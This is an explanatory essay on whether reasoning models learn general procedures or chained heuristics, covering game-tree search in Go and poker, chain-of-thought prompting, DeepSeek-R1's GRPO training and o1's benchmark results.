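# Reasoning Models and Test-Time Compute: General Problem-Solving or Chained Heuristics?

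## What a reasoning model is, and two views of what it has learned

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, usually because its developers rewarded it during training for correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Every major general-purpose model now goes through this kind of training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

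Reasoning models solve problems that their predecessors could not, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the training gives a model general problem-solving methods that would work in medicine or law as well as in the mathematics it trained on. Others think the model has learned many narrow tricks and how to combine them. The two are hard to tell apart from a model's output, because either could produce pages of mostly sensible working that end in a correct answer.

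### From base model to reasoning model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces everything the model writes, including its reasoning, which is why *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as repeated next-token prediction.

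Developers build the model in stages. In pre-training, they feed a network an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal weights until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions or work through problems. One way to add that tendency is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example solutions. When a stronger model writes those solutions, the procedure is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions highly capable models that researchers made this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

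In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. From here on, "RL" means this version. It only works where a program can check the answer. In mathematics, an answer key is enough. For code, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) explains that the check can be a test that many different correct programs would pass. Because the program checks only the final answer, the reward does not distinguish an elegant argument from a muddled one that reaches the same number.

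The working the model writes is its chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Each extra token requires another run of the whole network, so a long trace uses a lot of test-time compute, the computation spent answering a question rather than training the model. Writing a long trace lets the model do more computation on each problem and refer back to its intermediate results. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) suggests that it also allows smaller steps, each making the correct answer slightly more probable.

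The *International AI Safety Report* gives an example, adapted from real outputs, of two models answering a riddle: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? A model without reasoning training answers "a sugar cube" and then justifies this by explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model goes through the lines of the riddle, lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, writes that height and drowning have little to do with pencils or candles, and settles on the coffee bean.

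### Fast and slow thinking

People who write about these models often borrow a distinction from psychology between quick, automatic judgment (System 1) and slow, effortful deliberation (System 2). Daniel Kahneman made such dual-process theories famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In the usual example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5, and to work that out a person has to notice that something is wrong, hold back the first answer and do the sum.

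A reasoning model's judgment comes from its trained network, which produces each token in a single pass with no chance to reconsider. The model deliberates by writing a trace, where it can keep a candidate answer, compare it with others and drop it later. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats human deliberation in the same way, as "a specific, learned habit of thought" that consists of producing a long chain, with no separate second system behind it.

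The analogy is loose, and writers disagree about which models are fast and which are slow. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey, classes ordinary language models as fast and reasoning models as slow. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, counts all modern language models as slow because they write token by token, and reserves "System 1" for small models that return a decision in one or a few passes.

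A more serious problem with the borrowed terms is that "System 2" groups features that need not occur together. Psychologists have described slow thinking as sequential, rule-following, dependent on working memory and applicable across domains, among other features. *Dual Process Theory* points out that just six either-or features allow 64 combinations. A reasoning trace is slow and sequential by construction, but calling it "System 2" assumes that it also follows rules that hold across domains, which is what researchers dispute.

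The training method gives some reason for doubt. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) points out that this kind of RL resembles the fast system, since it strengthens whatever led to reward and does no planning. It is therefore a little odd that such training would produce something like deliberation. In the paper's analysis, the result depends largely on what the network already tends to do before the first reward.

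### Two views and a position between them

A heuristic here is a learned rule that works on a limited class of cases and may not work outside it. According to the many-heuristics view, long reasoning is a chain of such rules, in which each line of the trace triggers the next rule only because similar lines preceded that rule's use in successful attempts. A general procedure is a method whose steps apply unchanged to many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. According to the general-procedure view, training teaches models such methods, for example trying an approach, testing it and backing out if the test fails.

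The best-known evidence of heuristics inside a language model predates reasoning models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how pre-trained models complete a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" when the answer must be a single token. They found no subtraction algorithm, only neurons that respond to simple numerical patterns. One such neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180 when the result lies in that range. Many small increases of this kind add up to give 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce the behaviour, and 91% of the most important neurons fitted a recognisable type of heuristic.

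That experiment concerns answers given in a single pass, without written steps. A model that can write them out can subtract in columns: 16 − 8 is 8, borrow one, 11 − 6 is 5, borrow again, and 1 remains. Each of these subtractions might still rely on a bag of heuristics, but the column method works on numbers of any length. So a model could follow a general procedure even if it used narrow rules for each step. The dispute is about what determines the order of the steps.

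In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what reasoning models do as "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He suggests that the tokens of the trace work like mumbling to oneself to jog the memory. In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model "is reasoning like a human would". *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a study in a small artificial setting, reaches a conclusion closer to Bubeck's view: "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures."

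A third position lies between these, in which the individual steps stay narrow but training teaches a general skill of choosing among them. In a comment on Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), a reader suggests that imitation supplies the heuristics and RL perhaps improves the model's sense of "when to deploy which heuristic". Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion by experiment in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, but they use "heuristics" for the rules about when to act, and call the actions themselves, such as checking a result or backtracking, "mechanisms". The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes a similar distinction in humans, separating the capacity to deliberate from the ability to know when and how to do it (summarised in *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language*).

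### One puzzle, described three ways

Suppose a reasoning model is asked how many three-digit numbers contain at least one 7. In a typical trace, it might count 100 numbers with a 7 in the hundreds place, 90 with a 7 in the tens place and 90 with a 7 in the units place, and get 280. It then tries the same method on two-digit numbers and gets 10 + 9 = 19. When it lists those numbers, it finds only 18, because the method counted 77 twice. So it counts the three-digit numbers with no 7 instead. There are 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 of these, which leaves 900 − 648 = 252, the correct answer.

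On the many-heuristics view, the words "how many" and "digit" together trigger counting by position, which appears in many textbook solutions. Trying a smaller case is also common in digit problems. The phrase "at least one", together with a failed count, triggers counting the complement. Each of these heuristics is tied to this area of mathematics, so the model might not check for the same double counting in a hospital's patient statistics.

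A defender of the general-procedure view would say that the model proposed a method, tested it on a case small enough to verify, found the fault and replaced the method. On this view, those steps are not specific to digits and would apply just as well to the hospital's statistics.

The middle position attributes part of the trace to the base model and part to RL. On this view, the base model could already count by position, count the complement and try small cases, each on familiar kinds of problems. RL taught it when to use these skills. It learned to test a total built from overlapping groups before going on, and to drop the method if the test fails. This sense of timing might carry over to the hospital example, provided the base model has some way of checking patient statistics that the trained model can use at the right moment.

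### What each view predicts

The two views imply different results when a model trained on mathematics and code is tested in a domain absent from its training. If it has learned many heuristics, its gains should shrink as problems look less like the ones it practised on, and its failures should seem arbitrary to a person. If it has learned general procedures, the gains should appear wherever careful working helps. Nathan Lambert expected this second result in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*, arguing that writing out steps helps a model manage complexity in any subject. On the middle position, gains appear only where the base model already has suitable steps but uses them at the wrong times. Neither result is clear evidence, however. A model that knows no anatomy will gain little from checking its anatomical reasoning, however general its method of checking, and a model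 may do better in a new domain only because it has stopped giving the first answer it generates.

The traces are a second source of evidence. If a general procedure produced them, a check should be able to fail, a failed check should change what comes next, and the same structure should appear in problems with quite different vocabulary. A chain of heuristics could include text that sounds like checking but checks nothing, or steps that an experimenter can delete without affecting the answer. On the middle position, the steps should be familiar, but their order should depend on the state of the problem. However, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses in the Quanta essay, the text may not accurately describe the computation inside the model. A sound process could produce an untidy trace, and an unsound process could produce a tidy one.

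The remaining comparison is between a base model and its trained version. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes as unresolved whether RL teaches new reasoning skills or makes the model more efficient at producing what it already knows. On the middle position, a base model with outside help in timing its steps should recover much of the gain. The general-procedure view, in its stronger form, implies solutions that the base model could not assemble at all. One test, called pass@k, lets the base model try each problem many times and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Byrnes, in the discussion under his post, gives an example that shows why the result is hard to interpret. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in a hundred billion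 billion attempts, so in practice never. If training lifts each step to 95%, the model succeeds about 36% of the time. No step is new, and Byrnes would not call the result a new solution pathway, but someone else could reply that putting 20 steps together reliably is the skill in question.

Whether a method is new is also a separate question from whether it is general. RL could teach a model a new procedure that works only on one kind of puzzle, or it could bring out a general method the base model already had. Comparing the model with its base model mostly tests whether the method is new, and only tests in other domains can show whether it is general.

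### What depends on the answer

If reasoning models have learned general procedures, training a system for one task should also make it competent at others, including some that nobody meant to teach it. If they have learned many heuristics, competence has to be built up area by area. The RLHF Book's remark that progress in RL depends on the variety and depth of checkable problems would then describe a lasting limit, and domains without an easy check would lag behind. Developers could also build AI out of narrow systems, each strong in its own area and weak elsewhere, and choose a system's abilities by choosing what to train it on. The middle position would make this plan harder to carry out, because a general skill of choosing among narrow tools becomes more powerful with each tool added. On the question of trust, Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta that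 users want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

### Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

One could object that the whole dispute is about the meaning of "reasoning". In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely behavioural. On this view, a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests the paths it produces and corrects itself is reasoning, even if it understands nothing. They point out that people also often reason without understanding. Children learn by copying others before they grasp any principle, and adults use shortcuts that they could not justify. Kempt and Lavie compare the models' behaviour with Kahneman's fast thinking, whereas the usual comparison is with his slow thinking.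 They also conclude that "stochastic parrot", a 2021 label for language models that recombine words without understanding them, is no longer useful, because a parrot, unlike these models, does not learn from what it has just uttered.

Their opponents include Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who hold that real reasoning requires causal expectations about the world, which a system trained only on data cannot form. Kempt and Lavie grant much of this. They describe simulated reasoning as brittle and lacking common sense, but deny that this means it isn't reasoning at all. They can also cite a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who showed that a transformer (the standard design of language model) can solve a strictly larger class of problems if it writes intermediate steps than if it answers immediately. The theorem concerns what such a network could compute in principle, so it does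 not settle what a trained one actually computes.

Their argument about the word seems sound, at least if one accepts a behavioural definition. It does not decide between the two views, because both fit the definition. A model that reached 252 through a chain of rules about digits solved the problem by its own capacity, and so did one that used a method it could apply to any problem. Kempt and Lavie leave open whether reasoning models will share the biases of fast thinking. Finding out whether the model that counted the 7s would also catch the double counting in the hospital's statistics requires testing it on those statistics.

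## Before September 2024: search added to learned judgment

In the programs that beat the best human players of Go and poker, the general procedure is easy to identify because people wrote it. It was a search that looked ahead before each decision, using judgment learned in training, such as which moves looked promising and who was likely to win. Language models had no such search, but from 2021 researchers found a partial substitute by getting the models to write out their working.

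### One move of AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero picks a move.

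The program first gives the current position to a neural network for a quick judgment. In a single pass, the network returns a probability for every possible move and one value for the position, between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

Next comes Monte-Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one line at a time. The program runs 1,600 of these explorations, called simulations, in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every point, follows the move with the highest score:

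Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is how many times earlier simulations tried it, "total visits" counts all the moves tried from that position, c is a constant, and Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into Q for every move along the path.

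Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. The search has tried A 80 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B 15 times, with an average of 0.30. A now scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17, and B scores 0.30 + 0.1 × 10/16, or about 0.36, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, the search will eventually have tried it more often than A, and the program will play a move that its network had rated poorly.

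The search also trains the network. The program converts the visit counts into a set of search probabilities, π, and chooses its move from those. When the game ends, it records the winner, z. Training then pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π and its value v towards z, by minimising (z − v)² − π · log p plus a small penalty on large weights. In the example, the network would give B a higher probability after training, and the next search would start from that better estimate.

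*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the same scheme for the board game Hex and named it expert iteration. The network is a fast apprentice trained to imitate a slow expert, the tree search, and improving the network makes the search stronger. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) calls this "a cycle of mutual improvement". Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

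A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, below the 3,739 of the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points between the network with and without search means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Even after imitating its own search for 40 days, the network played far worse in a single pass than with search. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it learned "ladders" late, although human beginners learn them early. A ladder is a long chain of forced captures in which each move depends on the one before, which may be why it is hard to judge in a single pass.

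### Twenty seconds of poker

Noam Brown, who later worked on o1 at OpenAI, built poker programs as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In *RL for LLMs*, he recalls that one of them, Claudico, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. In a lecture at Stanford, he said it struck him that in such matches the programs, which had sometimes trained for two months on thousands of processors, played almost instantly from what amounted to a lookup table, while the humans took as long as five minutes over a difficult hand.

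Brown then gave his program time to think. According to VentureBeat, he said at the TED AI conference in 2024 that letting the program think for 20 seconds in a hand gave the same boost as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. At first he thought the result was a bug.

The original experiments are in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). Full poker has too many situations to solve, so programs of the time sorted similar hands into "buckets" and treated every hand in a bucket alike. The number of buckets corresponds to the size of the model. Search meant solving the rest of the hand again in finer detail once play reached a certain stage. In three simplified poker games, Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses than a perfect one would when the opponent knows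 exactly how to beat it. The table gives some of their results in thousandths of a big blind (a standard compulsory bet) per hand, with lower numbers better. The last column is for the most refined of their new search methods.

| Game | Buckets | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop game | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop game | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
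| Large flop game | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn game | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn game | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

Only the turn game fits Brown's account. In that game, as he told the Stanford audience, using 100 times as many buckets halves exploitability. Search cuts it by a factor of five or six, though he said about seven. If exploitability kept halving at that rate, matching search would take 44,000 to 180,000 times as many buckets, depending on the starting point, so 100,000 is a reasonable estimate.

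The 100,000-fold figure is still an extrapolation, and in this game the trend could not continue that far. The turn game has only about 55 million distinct card situations for each sequence of bets, so a program with 20,000 buckets could grow less than 3,000-fold before every situation had its own bucket and grouping no longer weakened its play. In the two flop games, adding buckets helps much more, and adding search to a 200-bucket program helps about as much as increasing its buckets 150-fold, or a little less. Search clearly helps a lot, but the 100,000 figure comes from extending one trend line in one game. Brown's estimate for Go, also about 100,000, comes from a rule of thumb that each doubling of model size and training adds 120 Elo points.

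The tables give no thinking times. The 20-second figure is similar to the pace of Pluribus, the six-player poker program Brown helped build in 2019, which took about 20 seconds per hand according to the forum commentary *Let's Read*. The similarity may be a coincidence.

### Why the searches stayed in their games

Both kinds of search relied on a lot of knowledge that the network had not learned. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, and a scoring rule that determined the winner. Its designers also built in the symmetry of the board. Silver and colleagues list these as the items someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. With replacements, the method carried over to other games, and AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess and shogi as well as Go.

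The forward search used in Go does not carry over to poker, where players hide their cards. Brown and Sandholm show why with a coin game. A coin lands, and only Alice sees it. She can sell it, which on average earns her 50 cents if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails. Or she can play, in which case Bob guesses the side and the winner takes a dollar from the loser. Bob's best policy is to guess heads 25% of the time. If the sale values for heads and tails are swapped, he should guess heads 75% of the time, although nothing about the guessing itself has changed. A search that looked only forward from Bob's decision would ignore the sale values and miss this change in his best policy.

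Researchers therefore had to devise separate methods for poker. Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals in January 2017, computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance. During play, it re-solved later parts of each hand, searching to the end of the hand and taking into account what its opponent could have gained elsewhere. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) found a way to stop the search earlier by letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. Running on a 4-core processor, their program beat two earlier top programs. For Pluribus, people chose four such strategies for each simulated player, which Scientific American's *Humans Fold* describes as the precomputed strategy and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising.

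Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe the techniques in Libratus as application-independent. The techniques could be used in other games with hidden information, but each new game still needs its rules and payoffs in a form that a program can search. In Imbue's 2023 interview *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown called the searches in poker and Go "relatively domain specific" and said that nobody had a truly general way to use extra computation when answering.

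Such a search is hard to apply to language. A Go player has at most 362 options, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. No rules determine which sentence may follow another in an argument, and most writing has no final score. A model of that period therefore used the same amount of computation for each token of its answer, however hard the question.

### Scratchpads and chains of thought

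The workaround was to store intermediate results in the model's own text. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues trained language models to write their steps in a "scratchpad" before answering, on tasks such as adding long numbers and predicting the output of a short Python program. The models did much better than when they had to answer immediately.

Wei and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), got a similar effect without further training by putting eight worked examples in front of each question. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 18% to 57%. A model that wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning did no better than when it answered directly, so the extra tokens helped only if their content was useful. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI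 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10% to 41% without worked examples, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question.

Researchers also learned to combine many chains. Google's Minerva, a model specialised in mathematics, went from 33.6% to 50.3% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems when it answered each question many times and took the most common answer. According to Brown's slides, such voting stops helping before 100 samples. In notes on the lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu attributes this to the samples tending to share mistakes and the correct answer sometimes not being the most common one.

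These gains were concentrated in a few kinds of task. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out steps helped a great deal in mathematics and symbolic puzzles, somewhat in formal logic, and hardly at all elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to medicine, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's working. Much of the benefit came from carrying out calculations rather than planning them, and a conventional program did the calculations better still.

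This fits the many-heuristics view, because models had seen worked steps mostly in mathematics. But the result would be the same if most law exam questions need knowledge and little step-by-step computation. Also, nobody had yet rewarded these models for using their steps well.

### What written steps make possible

Li and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that written steps make a transformer more powerful by letting it do serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the last.

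A ball is under the first of five cups, whose positions are numbered 1 to 5. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5. The ball moves to 4, then to 2, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 5. Whether the last swap moves the ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it, so a model cannot judge each swap separately and add up the results.

A model that answers immediately has to work out the final position in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. It could reduce the number of steps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes three rounds for 8 swaps and ten for 1,000. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than the network has layers for.

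If the model writes "4, 2, 2, 5", it only has to read the previous number and the next swap to produce each new number, which is the same amount of work for the thousandth swap as for the first. Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any computation of T elementary logical operations if it writes about T steps. Without written steps, such a network cannot solve the cup problem at every length, even if its width grows polynomially with the number of swaps. The proof of this limit is unconditional if the network's numerical precision is fixed, and depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory if the precision may grow slowly with the input.

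The result helps explain why steps matter so much in arithmetic and so little in recalling a fact. It does not show that a model will learn the step-by-step method in training. The model could just as well learn to write plausible positions that are sometimes wrong.

### Where thinking longer does not help

Brown has often used the fast/slow analogy to explain reasoning models, but in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that it hides how much slow thinking depends on fast thinking. He argued that training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to reason at length would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. The prompting experiments support him on this point. Wei and colleagues found large gains only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller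 models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly.

Game search was less limited in this way. AlphaGo Zero's search was useful even when its network was random, because the rules and the final score were correct however poor the network's evaluations were. In a language model, the same network proposes and evaluates each step, so when the model is weak, the search has no reliable signal to correct it.

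He also said that some questions gain little from deliberation, however capable the model is. Without web access, a model that has not learned a person's date of birth can at best narrow its guess by thinking longer. Deliberation can help more in tic-tac-toe, where all the information is on the board. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without reasoning training, played it reasonably well but made mistakes that deliberation would prevent.

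In The Transcript Desk's 2026 conversation *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, the researcher François Chaubard raised a harder case for test-time compute. He imagined a model that had only ever seen bubble sort, a slow sorting method, and argued that no amount of thinking would lead it to the much faster merge sort. Brown agreed that such a model would probably never get beyond what it knew, and gave this as a reason to pre-train on diverse data. He added that if a model had even a small chance of finding merge sort, the improvement would be easy to notice because merge sort would sort the list faster.

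## September 2024 to early 2025: training models to think at length

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with a list of test scores and a one-line description of its method, large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. It published no training details and hid the raw traces from users. Four months later, DeepSeek explained how it had trained a comparable model, R1, and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is therefore the clearest record of how a reasoning model is trained.

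### One round of training

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human solutions would limit what the model tried. In a short template, DeepSeek told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The problems came from mathematics, programming, multiple-choice science and logic, and a program could check each answer.

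In every training step the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 problems. The program gives an answer one reward for being correct and another, equally weighted, for using the markers. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each answer with the others written for the same problem, and gives it an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.

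In the earlier puzzle of counting the three-digit numbers that contain a 7, the right answer is 252 and a common wrong one is 280. A group of eight answers keeps the arithmetic short. All eight use the markers, so the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out. Three answers are correct, so the mean accuracy reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

| What the answer does | Answers | Reward | Advantage |
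|---|---|---|---|
| Tests its method on two-digit numbers, gets 252 | 2 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Tests its method, then makes an arithmetic slip | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Does not test, but counts the numbers without a 7 and gets 252 | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Does not test, gets 280 | 4 | 0 | −0.77 |

Training now makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so the correct steps in the answer with the mistake also become less probable.

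We can see the net effect by treating "test the method" as a single choice, which the model makes three times in eight. The advantages of the three answers that test add up to +1.81, and those of the other five to −1.81. Dividing 1.81 by the group size of eight gives a gradient of 0.23 on the log-odds of testing. With a step size of 1, the probability of testing rises from 37.5% to 43%. DeepSeek's actual step size was three millionths, and each update affects a vast number of choices at once, but the direction is the same.

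The full objective multiplies each answer's advantage by a ratio, which is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. GRPO clips this ratio to remove the incentive for changing the answer's probability too much in one update. It also adds a small penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

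If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right. A lone correct answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, so rare successes count heavily, but the model has to produce one first. (Whether the base model already had the useful behaviours is a question that researchers later tested directly.)

AlphaGo Zero learned much more from each game than GRPO learns from each trace, because its search supplied a target for every move, while GRPO assigns one reward to a trace of thousands of tokens. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how well a half-finished answer is going, much like AlphaGo Zero's value estimate. DeepSeek dropped that network partly to save computation, and partly because the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start of a long trace, which makes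 a half-finished trace hard to evaluate.

The update doesn't take into account why an answer succeeded. If the three "testing" answers had included the words "let me check" without any actual check, and had still been right, the update would have favoured those words just as strongly. Over many problems, a real test should lead to correct answers more often than an empty phrase does, which is the reason to expect this training to produce something like a procedure. But the training can also reinforce a phrase that merely tends to accompany correct answers.

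### Accuracy, length and the "aha moment"

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. (Early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9% because they use the first version of DeepSeek's paper.) On a separate set of competition problems, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

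The average answer grew longer throughout training, although no reward was based on length. Longer answers were more often correct, so training favoured them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That is slightly overstated, because at step 8,200 the researchers raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point.

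The paper's best-known claim is about a trace from partway through training, in which the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" before starting again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to rethink, and supported this with word counts. Ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent over training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

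The counts show that training changed how the model writes, and that nobody had given it examples to copy. They are weaker evidence of a new way of reasoning, because a count of "verify" doesn't show whether the model verified anything. In the printed example, the model restarts by squaring both sides again, and the text breaks off before it identifies any mistake. The late spike in "wait" also falls close to the step at which the researchers doubled the model's length limit, so that change may account for some of the suddenness.

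### What people added to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added human input when it trained R1, the model it offered to the public. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the few thousand results. It then ran a round of RL, SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

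After the first fine-tuning, on a small set of readable examples, the model solved 59.0% of the AIME problems, well below R1-Zero. The first round of RL raised this to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. Fine-tuning on the examples was therefore a poor substitute for RL on hard mathematics, though it made the model much better at following instructions.

R1 writes "I" in its traces where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun, because DeepSeek preferred a first-person style for its users. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid patterns in R1's traces "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and are not a sign of human-like intelligence.

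R1's gains were also uneven, and larger on the kinds of problems it had trained on more. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant built on the same base model, R1's rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces rose from 1134 to 2029. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in existing software, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek blamed the small amount of RL it had done on software engineering, where checking an answer takes a long time. Someone who thinks these models learn many separate heuristics would expect skill to grow mainly where the model practised. The comparison is rough, though, since fixing a large program also requires finding the right file and editing it correctly, which contest puzzles don't.

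### What o1 could do

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model without reasoning training. On the AIME, o1 solved 74.4% of problems in a single long attempt, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o 64 attempts and taking the most common answer raised its score only to 13.4%. Extra computation therefore helped GPT-4o little, at least in the form of many short attempts and a vote.

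The improvement on other subjects varied widely. The science questions below come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and MMLU is the broad exam used in the earlier prompting experiments.

| Test (single attempt) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 87% |
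| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 82% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 41% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 20% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 23% |

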